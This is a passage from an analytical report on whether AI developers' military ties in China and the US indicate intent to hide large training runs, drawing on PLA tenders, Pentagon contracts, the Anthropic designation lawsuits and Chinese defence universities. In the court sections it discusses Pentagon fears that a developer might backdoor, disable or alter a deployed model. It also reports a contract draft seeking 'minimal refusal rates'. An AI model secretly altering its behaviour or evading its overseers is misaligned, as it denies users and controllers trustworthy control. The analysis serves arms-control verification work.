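In a third example, a buyer wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and build a searchable library of fakes. Users could replace the faces and heads of people in a video with samples from the library and generate whole synthetic scenes with sound. Another request was for tools to detect such fakes.

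All of these buyers belong to the PLA, so a list of "PLA suppliers" would group together the companies that won their contracts. The same label can cover different kinds of work by a single company. iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts include one for a speech-processing and translation system and one for a decision-support system. An analyst who knows only that the company supplies the PLA cannot tell how these two contracts differ.

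The content of a request can also be evidence for or against prohibited intent, which the supplier's identity rarely is. None of the three examples above clearly requires a large training run. A deepfake system may be objectionable, and a torpedo is military, but a developer could build either with modest models and stay within the kind of agreement Daley imagines. Probasco and colleagues found that most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for trials and prototypes.

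Requests for computing power are more relevant. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA laboratory that asked in May 2025 for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which American export rules keep from China. The laboratory wanted them for electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. If the sixteen chips ran all year at 40 per cent of that speed, they would perform

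16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 operations.

Suppose an agreement required states to declare any training run above 10^25 operations. The laboratory would need about fifty years to reach that threshold with what it bought. The purchase might well break American export law, and the research is plainly military, but the laboratory could not use the purchase to carry out an undeclared run above the threshold.

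A request from July 2024 is harder to judge. A PLA unit sought 10 million "core hours" on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia's older V100 or A100 chips. "Core" usually refers to one of the dozens of cores in an ordinary processor, which would make this a fairly modest order. If the unit meant 10 million hours on whole A100s, the total would be about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, nearly half the imagined threshold, and an inspector would have good reason to ask what the unit wanted to compute. Either way, the quantity of computing is the useful clue, as it would be if the customer were a car maker.

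Requests are limited as evidence because they describe only what a buyer wanted. Probasco and colleagues cannot tell whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. The original documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually because of their sensitivity, so other researchers can't easily check its interpretation. Awards also appear in separate documents from requests, so to learn which company agreed to build the deepfake library, an analyst would have to find the matching award notice, if the PLA published one.

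### Does fusion work?

American officials and analysts have disagreed for years about how far China has merged its civilian and military technology. The extent of the merging affects how common military ties are, and so how much a tie can reveal about intent.

US vice president Mike Pence made the same alarmed claim as Pompeo, that companies in China must share their technology with the military. Defense One's *The big threat left out of Xi's parade* draws a similar picture from the CSET award data and calls the small AI suppliers "weaponized" startups. It notes that most of them are not under American sanctions and concludes that China is trying to trick consumers around the world into buying products that strengthen its military. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the absence of sanctions reflects American policy, and a young drone company that sells to farmers and to the PLA may simply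 want both kinds of customer. The same article observes that this part of the Chinese economy looks a good deal like Silicon Valley.

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai, who wrote the CNAS study, argued in 2021 that fusion was still mostly an aspiration. They read Xi's constant attention to the policy as a sign of frustration, since a government rarely needs to keep launching reforms that have already worked. They cited an estimate that 2 per cent of private high-tech firms did defence work, up from under 1 per cent in 2010, which was a small gain for nearly a decade of effort. In 2016 only about 1,000 private companies held the certificate that firms need to develop or produce advanced weapons. China had announced more than 35 fusion investment funds with planned capital of over $68.5 billion, but some apparently never spent what they raised, or claimed to have raised more than they had. The rules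 also barred companies with foreign investors from the licences needed to take part fully, which shut out many of the leading technology firms.

The newer records support parts of both accounts. Private suppliers clearly matter. Nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions, and succeeded in 61 per cent of their recorded bids, against 63 per cent for state-owned enterprises. The success rates are only roughly comparable, because each notice names only the three most competitive bidders. One of these vendors, Sichuan Tengden, sold the PLA Rocket Force a complete combat drone, a kind of order that used to go only to state-owned firms. But Tengden has an unusually military background for a private company, because its founder had helped to design fighter jets at a state institute.

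The records are evidence against the idea that the state simply orders companies to contribute. At least 2,229 organisations bid for this work and won none of it. A military that could take whatever technology it liked would not need to invite bids, compare prices and turn most applicants away. Many requests are also open only to bidders that have operated for at least three years, which excludes the kind of young company that fusion is meant to attract.

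The figure of 243 vendors out of 338 probably overstates how far the PLA has opened up to companies outside the traditional defence industry. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to reach these companies, so public notices should include more of them than classified notices do. A 2021 CSET study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy had already found that most AI suppliers in the PLA contracts it examined from 2020 were private technology companies rather than state-owned defence firms. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear whether fusion policy is responsible for the part that such companies now play.

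The PLA buys many small AI products from many small firms, but most of the money still goes to the conglomerates it has always used, so these records don't fit either side's slogan.

### When the PLA downloads a model

Companies such as DeepSeek and Meta publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these models on a private network without the developer's knowledge.

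*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank the Jamestown Foundation, found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. In McFaul and Bresnick's own collection, one unit wanted a system for translation, question answering and flight path analysis. Another wanted one to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted help with "psychological attack" and propaganda.

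Estimates of the scale vary. Reuters found DeepSeek in about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News. It could not verify all of the tenders that Jamestown had seen, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The counts may differ only because Reuters and Jamestown searched differently. Even the larger count is small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the platform carries every day, according to Cheung and Lau.

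The Chinese military's use of DeepSeek does not prove that military-civil fusion works, because a military can download the model for free without any such policy. Some analysts still treat it as proof. For example, *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), from the Washington think tank FDD, says that it showcases Beijing's success with the policy.

Military use of a model also doesn't require the developer's help. Cheung and Lau found that private firms won most of the contracts to build DeepSeek-based tools for the PLA. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a hardware company that builds its machines mainly around Huawei chips. The contract ties 100 Trust to the military, while DeepSeek's name appears in the product description, much as a popular database's name might.

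PLA use of a released model is weak evidence about the developer, because the PLA chooses models mainly for how good, cheap and easy to run they are. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, make China's most capable models. A PLA unit that wants a good Chinese model will end up with a commercial one whether or not its developer is hiding anything, so the likelihood ratio should be close to 1. It might rise slightly above 1 if only companies with many chips can make models worth using, since those companies could also carry out a forbidden run, but anyone who tests the model can already see that its developer has that capability.

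Meta's case is a useful test of this reasoning, because hardly anyone suspects the company of working for the PLA. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military tool they had built on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that two of the three institutions involved belong to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, according to The Japan Times (2024). The researchers trained it further on 100,000 military conversation records, The Decoder reported. Meta said the PLA had no authorisation to use the model, and the model's licence forbade military uses, but a company has little control over a model it has released.

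If the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models is evidence of DeepSeek's intent, then by the same reasoning ChatBIT is evidence of Meta's. Military use is also possible when a developer does not offer its models for download, as Anthropic does not. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train systems for defence work.

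A developer's own decisions are better evidence of its intent. In November 2024, Meta changed its policy to let American government agencies use Llama, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies. Meta itself made that choice about a military customer, whereas someone else chose to build ChatBIT.

| What an outsider learns | Who made the decision | Relevance to a forbidden training run |
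|---|---|---|
| PLA researchers adapt a released model | The researchers | Almost none |
| A PLA unit names a model in a tender, and another company installs it | The unit and the installer | Almost none |
| The developer itself adapts a model for the PLA or provides support | The developer | A real military tie, but probably permitted work |
| The developer acquires chips and conceals them | The developer | Direct evidence that an undeclared run is possible |

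PLA use still matters. McFaul and Bresnick want to know whether selling advanced chips to China would help its armed forces, and whether DeepSeek approves of the military's use has little bearing on that. A tender can be good evidence of the PLA's capabilities even when it is poor evidence of the developer's intent.

### The case against DeepSeek

An unnamed senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations, and that this support went "above and beyond open-source access" to its models. According to NDTV, the official said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions and that its name appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of the PLA and affiliated organisations.

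The 150 mentions are weak evidence, since a buyer can name DeepSeek in a tender without contacting the company, and Reuters could not verify the number. The claim about services is more serious because it concerns DeepSeek's own actions and, if true, would establish a military tie. But the official released no contract or description of the work, so outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek's engineers built a targeting system or helped a laboratory install a chatbot.

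DeepSeek did not answer Reuters's questions about its privacy practices or its chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries did not comment. The silence proves little, because a company under threat of sanctions has reason to say nothing whether or not it is guilty.

Washington's later decisions help little in judging the evidence. The United States nearly blacklisted DeepSeek for its alleged military and intelligence work, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them. China's government objected publicly (SecurityWeek, *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems*,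 2026). A government that weighs diplomacy when it draws up a blacklist may leave off a company that it believes guilty.

In November 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives published further purchasing records. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a notice that specified DeepSeek for a cyber range (a practice network), to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". McFaul and Bresnick quote the same phrases from a notice that they date to March 2025, so the two notices may be for the same project. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, though the content of the records is alarming. They also examined records from American companies that use some of the same Chinese model families.

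The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, several times, most recently in August. From this the committees inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had some kind of link. Such visits are better evidence of a tie than any number of tenders that mention Zhipu's models, because visiting an office requires some contact with the developer and downloading a model does not. However, the committees did not say what the visitors discussed, and the visits could have been sales meetings.

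For a training-run agreement, the most relevant accusation against DeepSeek concerns its access to restricted chips rather than its ties to the PLA. The State Department official also said that the company had tried to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia and was seeking remote access to data centres there. Three sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the United States banned their sale to China, while Nvidia said its own review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s. A secret training run would need hidden chips, and the inspectors in Daley's scheme would look for them by comparing reported chip use with chip inventories. Inspectors would have a reason to count a smuggler's chips even if the company only wanted to build a better chatbot and had never dealt with the military.

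## Western defence contracts with frontier AI developers

The claim that DeepSeek provides services to the PLA rests largely on the word of one unnamed official. American frontier developers' work for the Pentagon is easier for an analyst in Beijing to confirm, because the Pentagon announces its contracts with them.

### Who holds what

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to four AI developers: Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and xAI (Grok).

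A contract's ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may pay. The companies were to compete for individual task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*, so one could earn much less than another. When OpenAI won a similar agreement in June 2025, the Pentagon valued it at $200 million in its notice but committed only about $2 million at the outset. The full $200 million is more than a thousand times the PLA's average contract with a nontraditional vendor, while the initial commitment is about twelve times that average.

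An observer looking for a forbidden training run who mistook the contract ceilings for spending would wrongly conclude that the Pentagon had given each of the four companies enough money for one. Assuming a round price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its full speed, $200 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, some 14 times the threshold of 10^25 imagined earlier, while $2 million buys about a seventh of the threshold.

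Even the full $200 million would be small for these companies. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue in 2026. Spread over two years, $200 million would equal about half of 1 per cent of that revenue each year. Unlike Fairchild Semiconductor in its early years, Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's direct business with little financial harm, provided the Pentagon took no further action against it.

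The public learned what the four companies had agreed to do only after The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the documents. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily blacked out. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting". All four agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information with the Pentagon. An amendment to OpenAI's, dated 27 February 2026, also allows the company's engineers to work inside combatant commands. These ties are closer than those recorded in most PLA award notices. But the work Biddle describes is adapting and using models, which an agreement like Daley's would permit, though outsiders cannot tell what the blacked-out passages cover.

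In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a second round of agreements, this time for classified networks. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. A July letter to the Pentagon from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) lists eight companies, adding Oracle. The list does not reliably show who trains frontier models, since Nvidia mainly sells chips and Reflection AI, a start-up, had yet to announce a commercial product. SiliconANGLE found it unclear which products the agreements covered.

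By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He expected to finish within the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

| Developer | July 2025 award | May 2026 classified-network agreement | Position in autumn 2026 |
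|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | None | The Pentagon excludes its products, and Anthropic is contesting this in court |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Yes | Gemini is on the Pentagon's general AI portal, GenAI.mil |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Yes | ChatGPT is on the portal and in Maven, a military data and targeting system |
| xAI | Up to $200 million | Yes, through SpaceX | Grok is on the portal and in Maven |

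Grok and ChatGPT did not join Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

European developers have military ties too. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company that trains large models. The agreement gives the military access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure. It sets terms for later orders, so, like the ceiling on an American contract, it does not show how much will be spent. A year earlier, Mistral had partnered with Helsing, a German company that makes military AI and drones.

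### What Anthropic refused

Most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's break with the Pentagon comes from a lawsuit in which both sides had to produce documents. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) quotes emails, memoranda and sworn declarations from both.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its rules for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the military used its model.

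In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Michael that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

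The Pentagon was worried about control. Michael later declared that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the military would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its two lines. Anthropic was offering an exception to its own rule, but a commander might reasonably dislike having to call a supplier during an operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backs the administration, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a product the armed forces depend on.

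Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it still refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might force it to comply by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hegseth was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

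Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Kahn noted that the United States had never before applied the label to an American company.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained the same two limits, and the company later named a third, on "high-stakes automated decisions". Yet OpenAI had also agreed to let its models be used for "any lawful purpose". Kahn could not tell how both statements could be true and suggested that the contract might restate existing law and policy on surveillance and lethal force. OpenAI also said it would rely on safeguards built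 into its models, on running the models in its own cloud and on having security-cleared staff involved. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to a supplier's power to enforce them by contract.

### Two courts and one refusal

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors", and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The Pentagon made its formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court on 9 March.

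On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the statute. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim about backdoors. Neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic.

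Lin doubted that the distrust was genuine. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for two years and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". By April, officials were discussing with the company how to use Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills.

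The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, ended differently. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 supply-chain law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that the majority avoided Lin's conclusion about free speech by holding that Anthropic was excluded for refusing contract terms, not for its public statements.

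Both courts faced the problem that the Pentagon could not observe whether Anthropic intended to tamper with Claude, so it used the company's refusal as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of tampering. A saboteur would do better to sign the contract and keep quiet than to refuse in public and offer to help find a replacement, so the refusal should count slightly against sabotage. Katsas described a different danger, that a company might sincerely object to some uses and train its next model to decline them. A refusal is some evidence of that danger, since a company with no objections would have no reason to train its model that way.

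The Pentagon can also check for tampering more directly, because it and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that the technology is too unpredictable for such tests to be reassuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao called it "a fundamental black box". That may be a good reason to worry about AI in weapons systems, but it doesn't justify singling out Anthropic, because its competitors' models are black boxes as well.

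On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points instead of on what Congress said about the threats it had in mind. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted in late November that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own work, but Lin's ruling rejects the ban on military contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

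### What an analyst in Beijing could infer

A Chinese analyst trying to work out which American developer is most likely to hide a large training run would learn little from the Pentagon's July 2025 awards. The four recipients are among the leaders of the field, as is Meta, which received no such award but had opened its models to American agencies. If four of these five developers have a Pentagon contract, the likelihood ratio of a contract cannot be much higher than 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, even if every developer that would hide a run has one. A prior of 2 per cent would rise to about 2.5 per cent.

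Five companies are too few for a proper estimate, but they look more like the fused economy in the invented example than the separated one. The evidence that military ties are nearly universal among frontier developers is better for the United States than for China, where the purchasing records mostly concern small suppliers.

The Chinese experts whom CNAS cited saw the United States as the leader in military-civil fusion before these contracts existed. Anyone who holds that view would expect another Pentagon contract whether or not the company has anything to hide.

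Chinese military planners have a different reason to study the contracts. Running several frontier models on its classified networks may make the Pentagon a more capable opponent, which would matter to them even if every American company fully complied with an agreement on training runs. McFaul and Bresnick study the PLA's use of DeepSeek for much the same reason.

Anthropic's expulsion shows that a Pentagon contract is a poor indicator of whether a developer intends to conduct a prohibited training run. In the last week of February 2026, the company went from close Pentagon partner to outcast. The dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and neither side's demands concerned the size of Anthropic's training runs or whether it would declare them. Over a weekend, an analyst who used Pentagon contracts as the indicator would have had to lower the estimated chance of a secret run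 for reasons unrelated to training.

Anthropic's military ties did not end with Hegseth's ban. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces used Claude in the bombing of Iran despite the ban, including to identify targets. According to SiliconANGLE, the Pentagon was reportedly also using Mythos in May. When a reporter asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Even the developer may therefore be unable to tell an inspector how the military uses its model.

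Security clearances may be nearly as common among frontier AI developers as defence contracts, because any company that supports classified networks needs people with clearances, and OpenAI says it has them. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance may therefore be little more useful to an analyst than its contract.

### Are American ties different in kind?

A defender of the American companies could object that a Pentagon contract is a different kind of tie from a PLA contract, and that a list of contracts leaves out the most important difference. On this view, a company in the United States can turn the military down, the public can read its contracts, and independent courts can stop the government from punishing it.

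Anthropic turned the military down and remains in business. Chinese companies such as Didi also resist their government, but less openly. Anthropic published its refusal and sued. People in Beijing can read all of this, including the brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in Anthropic's support even though their employers were supplying the Pentagon.

The refusal was expensive for Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition. A smaller company might have given in, and other developers have now seen what can happen if they refuse. According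 to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand.

The American government can also compel companies under the Defense Production Act. A president can use the act in peacetime because, unlike the main requisition power in China's draft mobilisation law, it does not require a decision to mobilise. Hegseth chose the designation instead, which left open whether the act can force a developer to drop its terms of use.

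European governments have similar powers. France's military planning law of 2023 widened the state's power to requisition people, goods and services, and it covers Mistral. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the dispute could not take this form in Europe. That may be true of the American designation, which rests on American supply-chain laws.

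An American company that signs a Pentagon contract when it could have refused shows that it is willing to do military work. A Chinese company's help to the PLA reveals little about its aims if the company has little choice. So the more Beijing believes that American companies are free to refuse, the more it should infer about their aims from the contracts they sign. Those aims are still military and mostly lawful, and being willing to help the Pentagon with logistics or targeting does not imply being willing to hide a training run.

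The Pentagon discloses less than the defender suggests. It announced the July 2025 awards, but The Intercept had to sue to see the terms. Warren complains in her letter that the Pentagon has told Congress and the public little about how it uses these tools. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a company more than $100,000 for research on generative AI, then released documents with page after page completely blacked out. The PLA's published award notices have gaps, but they often include the winner and the price.

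Released documents can be unreliable as well. One version of OpenAI's contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning it would rarely decline a military request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon now say that it was a draft and that OpenAI rejected the clause. They may be right, but an analyst in Beijing cannot check this when the Pentagon's own lawyer was unsure which text was in force.

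The courts are the strongest part of the defence. A federal judge examined the government's stated reasons, called its measures "illegal and baseless" and ordered it to stop. The appeals court ruled for the government on the designation before it, with a published dissent. The government would hardly have lost the first case if it controlled the courts, though a sceptic in Beijing might point out that Trump appointed both judges in the appeals court majority.

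American judges are also more cautious when the stakes are military. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It decided that having judges manage the Pentagon's AI supply during an active war would be worse than the financial harm to one company. A dispute over a secret training programme might involve a similar emergency, and much of the evidence would be classified.

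| Claimed difference | What an outsider can verify | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can refuse | Anthropic refused in public, sued and stayed in business | Whether other companies gave way in private, and what they accepted |
| The public can read the contracts | The companies' names, the ceilings and parts of the text | Actual spending, blacked-out clauses and classified orders |
| Courts are independent | One judge ruled against the president's order, and an appeals judge dissented from a ruling for the Pentagon | How courts would treat a classified programme that the government called urgent |

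The differences that an outsider can verify all concern companies that are unwilling to cooperate with their government. If the American government tried to force a developer into a secret training run, the developer might sue, its employees might protest, and China might learn of it from press reports. That should give Beijing some reassurance about coercion. But a developer that wanted to take part would have no reason to go to court, and neither would one that was hiding a run for its own commercial purposes. To detect those runs, Chinese inspectors would need access to the chip inventories and computing logs of American data centres, and American inspectors would need the same access in China.

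## University ties and defence research funding

An analyst who finds no contract between an AI company and an army can still look at where the company's researchers studied and whom they publish with. In China this search will usually find a link to the defence industry. CSET's *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce* concludes that the vast majority of the country's civilian universities have at least some connection to it. The analyst therefore needs to establish how close a particular connection is, and whether it reveals anything about a company that later hires a graduate.

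### How ASPI grades Chinese universities

The China Defence Universities Tracker, a database from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, is the standard reference on Chinese universities' defence ties. The US State Department helped fund its 2019 launch. According to ASPI's *The 2025 expansion* (2025), almost every institution in the database is rated low, medium, high or very high risk. The rating depends mainly on how many defence laboratories and defence research topics the institution has, how closely it works with arms manufacturers, which government agency supervises it, and whether anyone has linked it to espionage or similar misconduct. ASPI sometimes considers other factors, and it rated Shanghai University high risk partly because of the university's links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China seas.

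ASPI intends the ratings for foreign universities, companies and governments that are considering work with a Chinese institution. A high rating indicates a risk that their research could help the PLA. ASPI says that the tracker is "not a blacklist" and not a tool for profiling individuals, so using the ratings to judge a company by its employees' degrees goes against ASPI's stated purpose.

*China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019) rated 87 civilian universities, 20 of them as very high risk, 23 as high risk, and 44 as medium or low risk. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute chose institutions that had military or security links or a known connection to espionage or human rights abuses, so they are not typical of Chinese civilian universities.

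In September 2025 ASPI expanded the tracker to more than 180 institutions and revised the ratings. *ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker*, the announcement in ASPI's magazine The Strategist, explains that dozens of leading universities had moved closer to state-owned arms makers since 2019. ASPI now updates the tracker every month. The September 2026 release added eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau. The November release added a computer vision laboratory to the list of defence laboratories at Northwestern Polytechnical University. It also recorded that Dalian Maritime University had opened an engineering institute with the University of Strathclyde in Scotland, a connection that reveals little about the military.

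The PLA purchasing records allow a rough check on the ratings. McFaul and colleagues found 51 universities that won at least two AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 29 were rated high or very high at the time, 14 were rated medium or low, and eight were not in the tracker. By Joske's totals, that is about two-thirds of the universities with higher ratings and one-third of those with lower ones, though both shares are probably a little too high because ASPI added 15 universities in 2021. Universities with higher ratings were therefore roughly twice as likely to win these contracts.

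The tracker's ratings are useful, but they miss many universities that win defence contracts. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Beijing University of Technology, which was not in the tracker, won a contract for a prototype that lets a swarm of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

Publishing the ratings also reduced the public evidence behind them. After the 2019 launch, some of the Chinese government and university web pages that ASPI had cited disappeared. ASPI keeps the dead links because a few are the last public trace of sensitive facts such as a university's security clearance. Finding no military ties is therefore weaker evidence today that none exist than it was in 2018.

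### The Seven Sons and their civilian half

The best-known defence universities are the Seven Sons: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024) describes them as neither civilian universities nor purely military academies. After 1949 China copied the Soviet system, in which ministries ran their own universities, and in 1961 a defence commission took charge of the original seven. Shanghai Jiao Tong University and one other have since left the group. Since 2008 the Seven Sons have answered to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the arms industry and regulates telecommunications and software. The ministry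 funds them and has a large say in who leads them.

Joske thinks the Seven Sons of National Defence are more accurately described as defence universities than as civilian ones. About half of their research spending goes to defence, which supports his view. The share was 52 per cent at Harbin Institute of Technology in 2018 and is roughly 60 per cent at Beihang. All seven also hold the highest of the three levels of security credentials that China grants to universities and companies, which allows them to do top-secret weapons work. Joske identified only one other university with this credential.

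The other half of the research money pays for civilian work, and the universities publish much of it. Murphy finds that their English-language papers are mostly in electrical engineering and materials science, with many also in computer science. Murphy accepts that working with these universities carries extra risk but advises foreign academics to look at the particular project, people and field as well. An AI company considering a job applicant from Beihang would do the same.

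All seven of China's "Seven Sons of National Defence" universities sell AI-related goods or services to the PLA. McFaul and colleagues counted 114 contracts in 2023 and 2024, 33 of them with Northwestern Polytechnical University. Harbin Engineering University won a contract to model how a swarm of underwater drones should reorganise its mission.

| Research institutions that won at least two contracts | AI-related PLA contracts, 2023–24 |
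|---|---|
| Seven Sons | 114 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes | 92 |
| Other universities and institutes | 217 |
| Total | 423 |

(The study gives 224 for the third row, but 217 fits its total.)

Defence and civilian universities differ less in these records than in the official hierarchy. Shanghai Jiao Tong, now a civilian university, won 15 contracts, about the average for the Seven Sons and more than Harbin Engineering University's ten. Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research, won seven. A company that works with the best AI department in its city may well be working with a university that supplies the PLA.

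Military links have also spread through agreements for the "joint construction" of universities, under which the state agency for the defence industry helps to fund a university and expand its defence research. Joske counted 101 such agreements since 1999, covering 61 universities, and 57 of the agreements dated from the previous five years. Murphy notes that joint construction began in Guangdong in the early 1990s as an education reform and that the agriculture and health ministries have used it too, which English-language accounts often leave out. In 2011 the defence agency took part in only four of 39 such arrangements between ministries and local governments. The phrase alone is therefore weak evidence of military links, though a recent agreement with the defence agency is stronger evidence.

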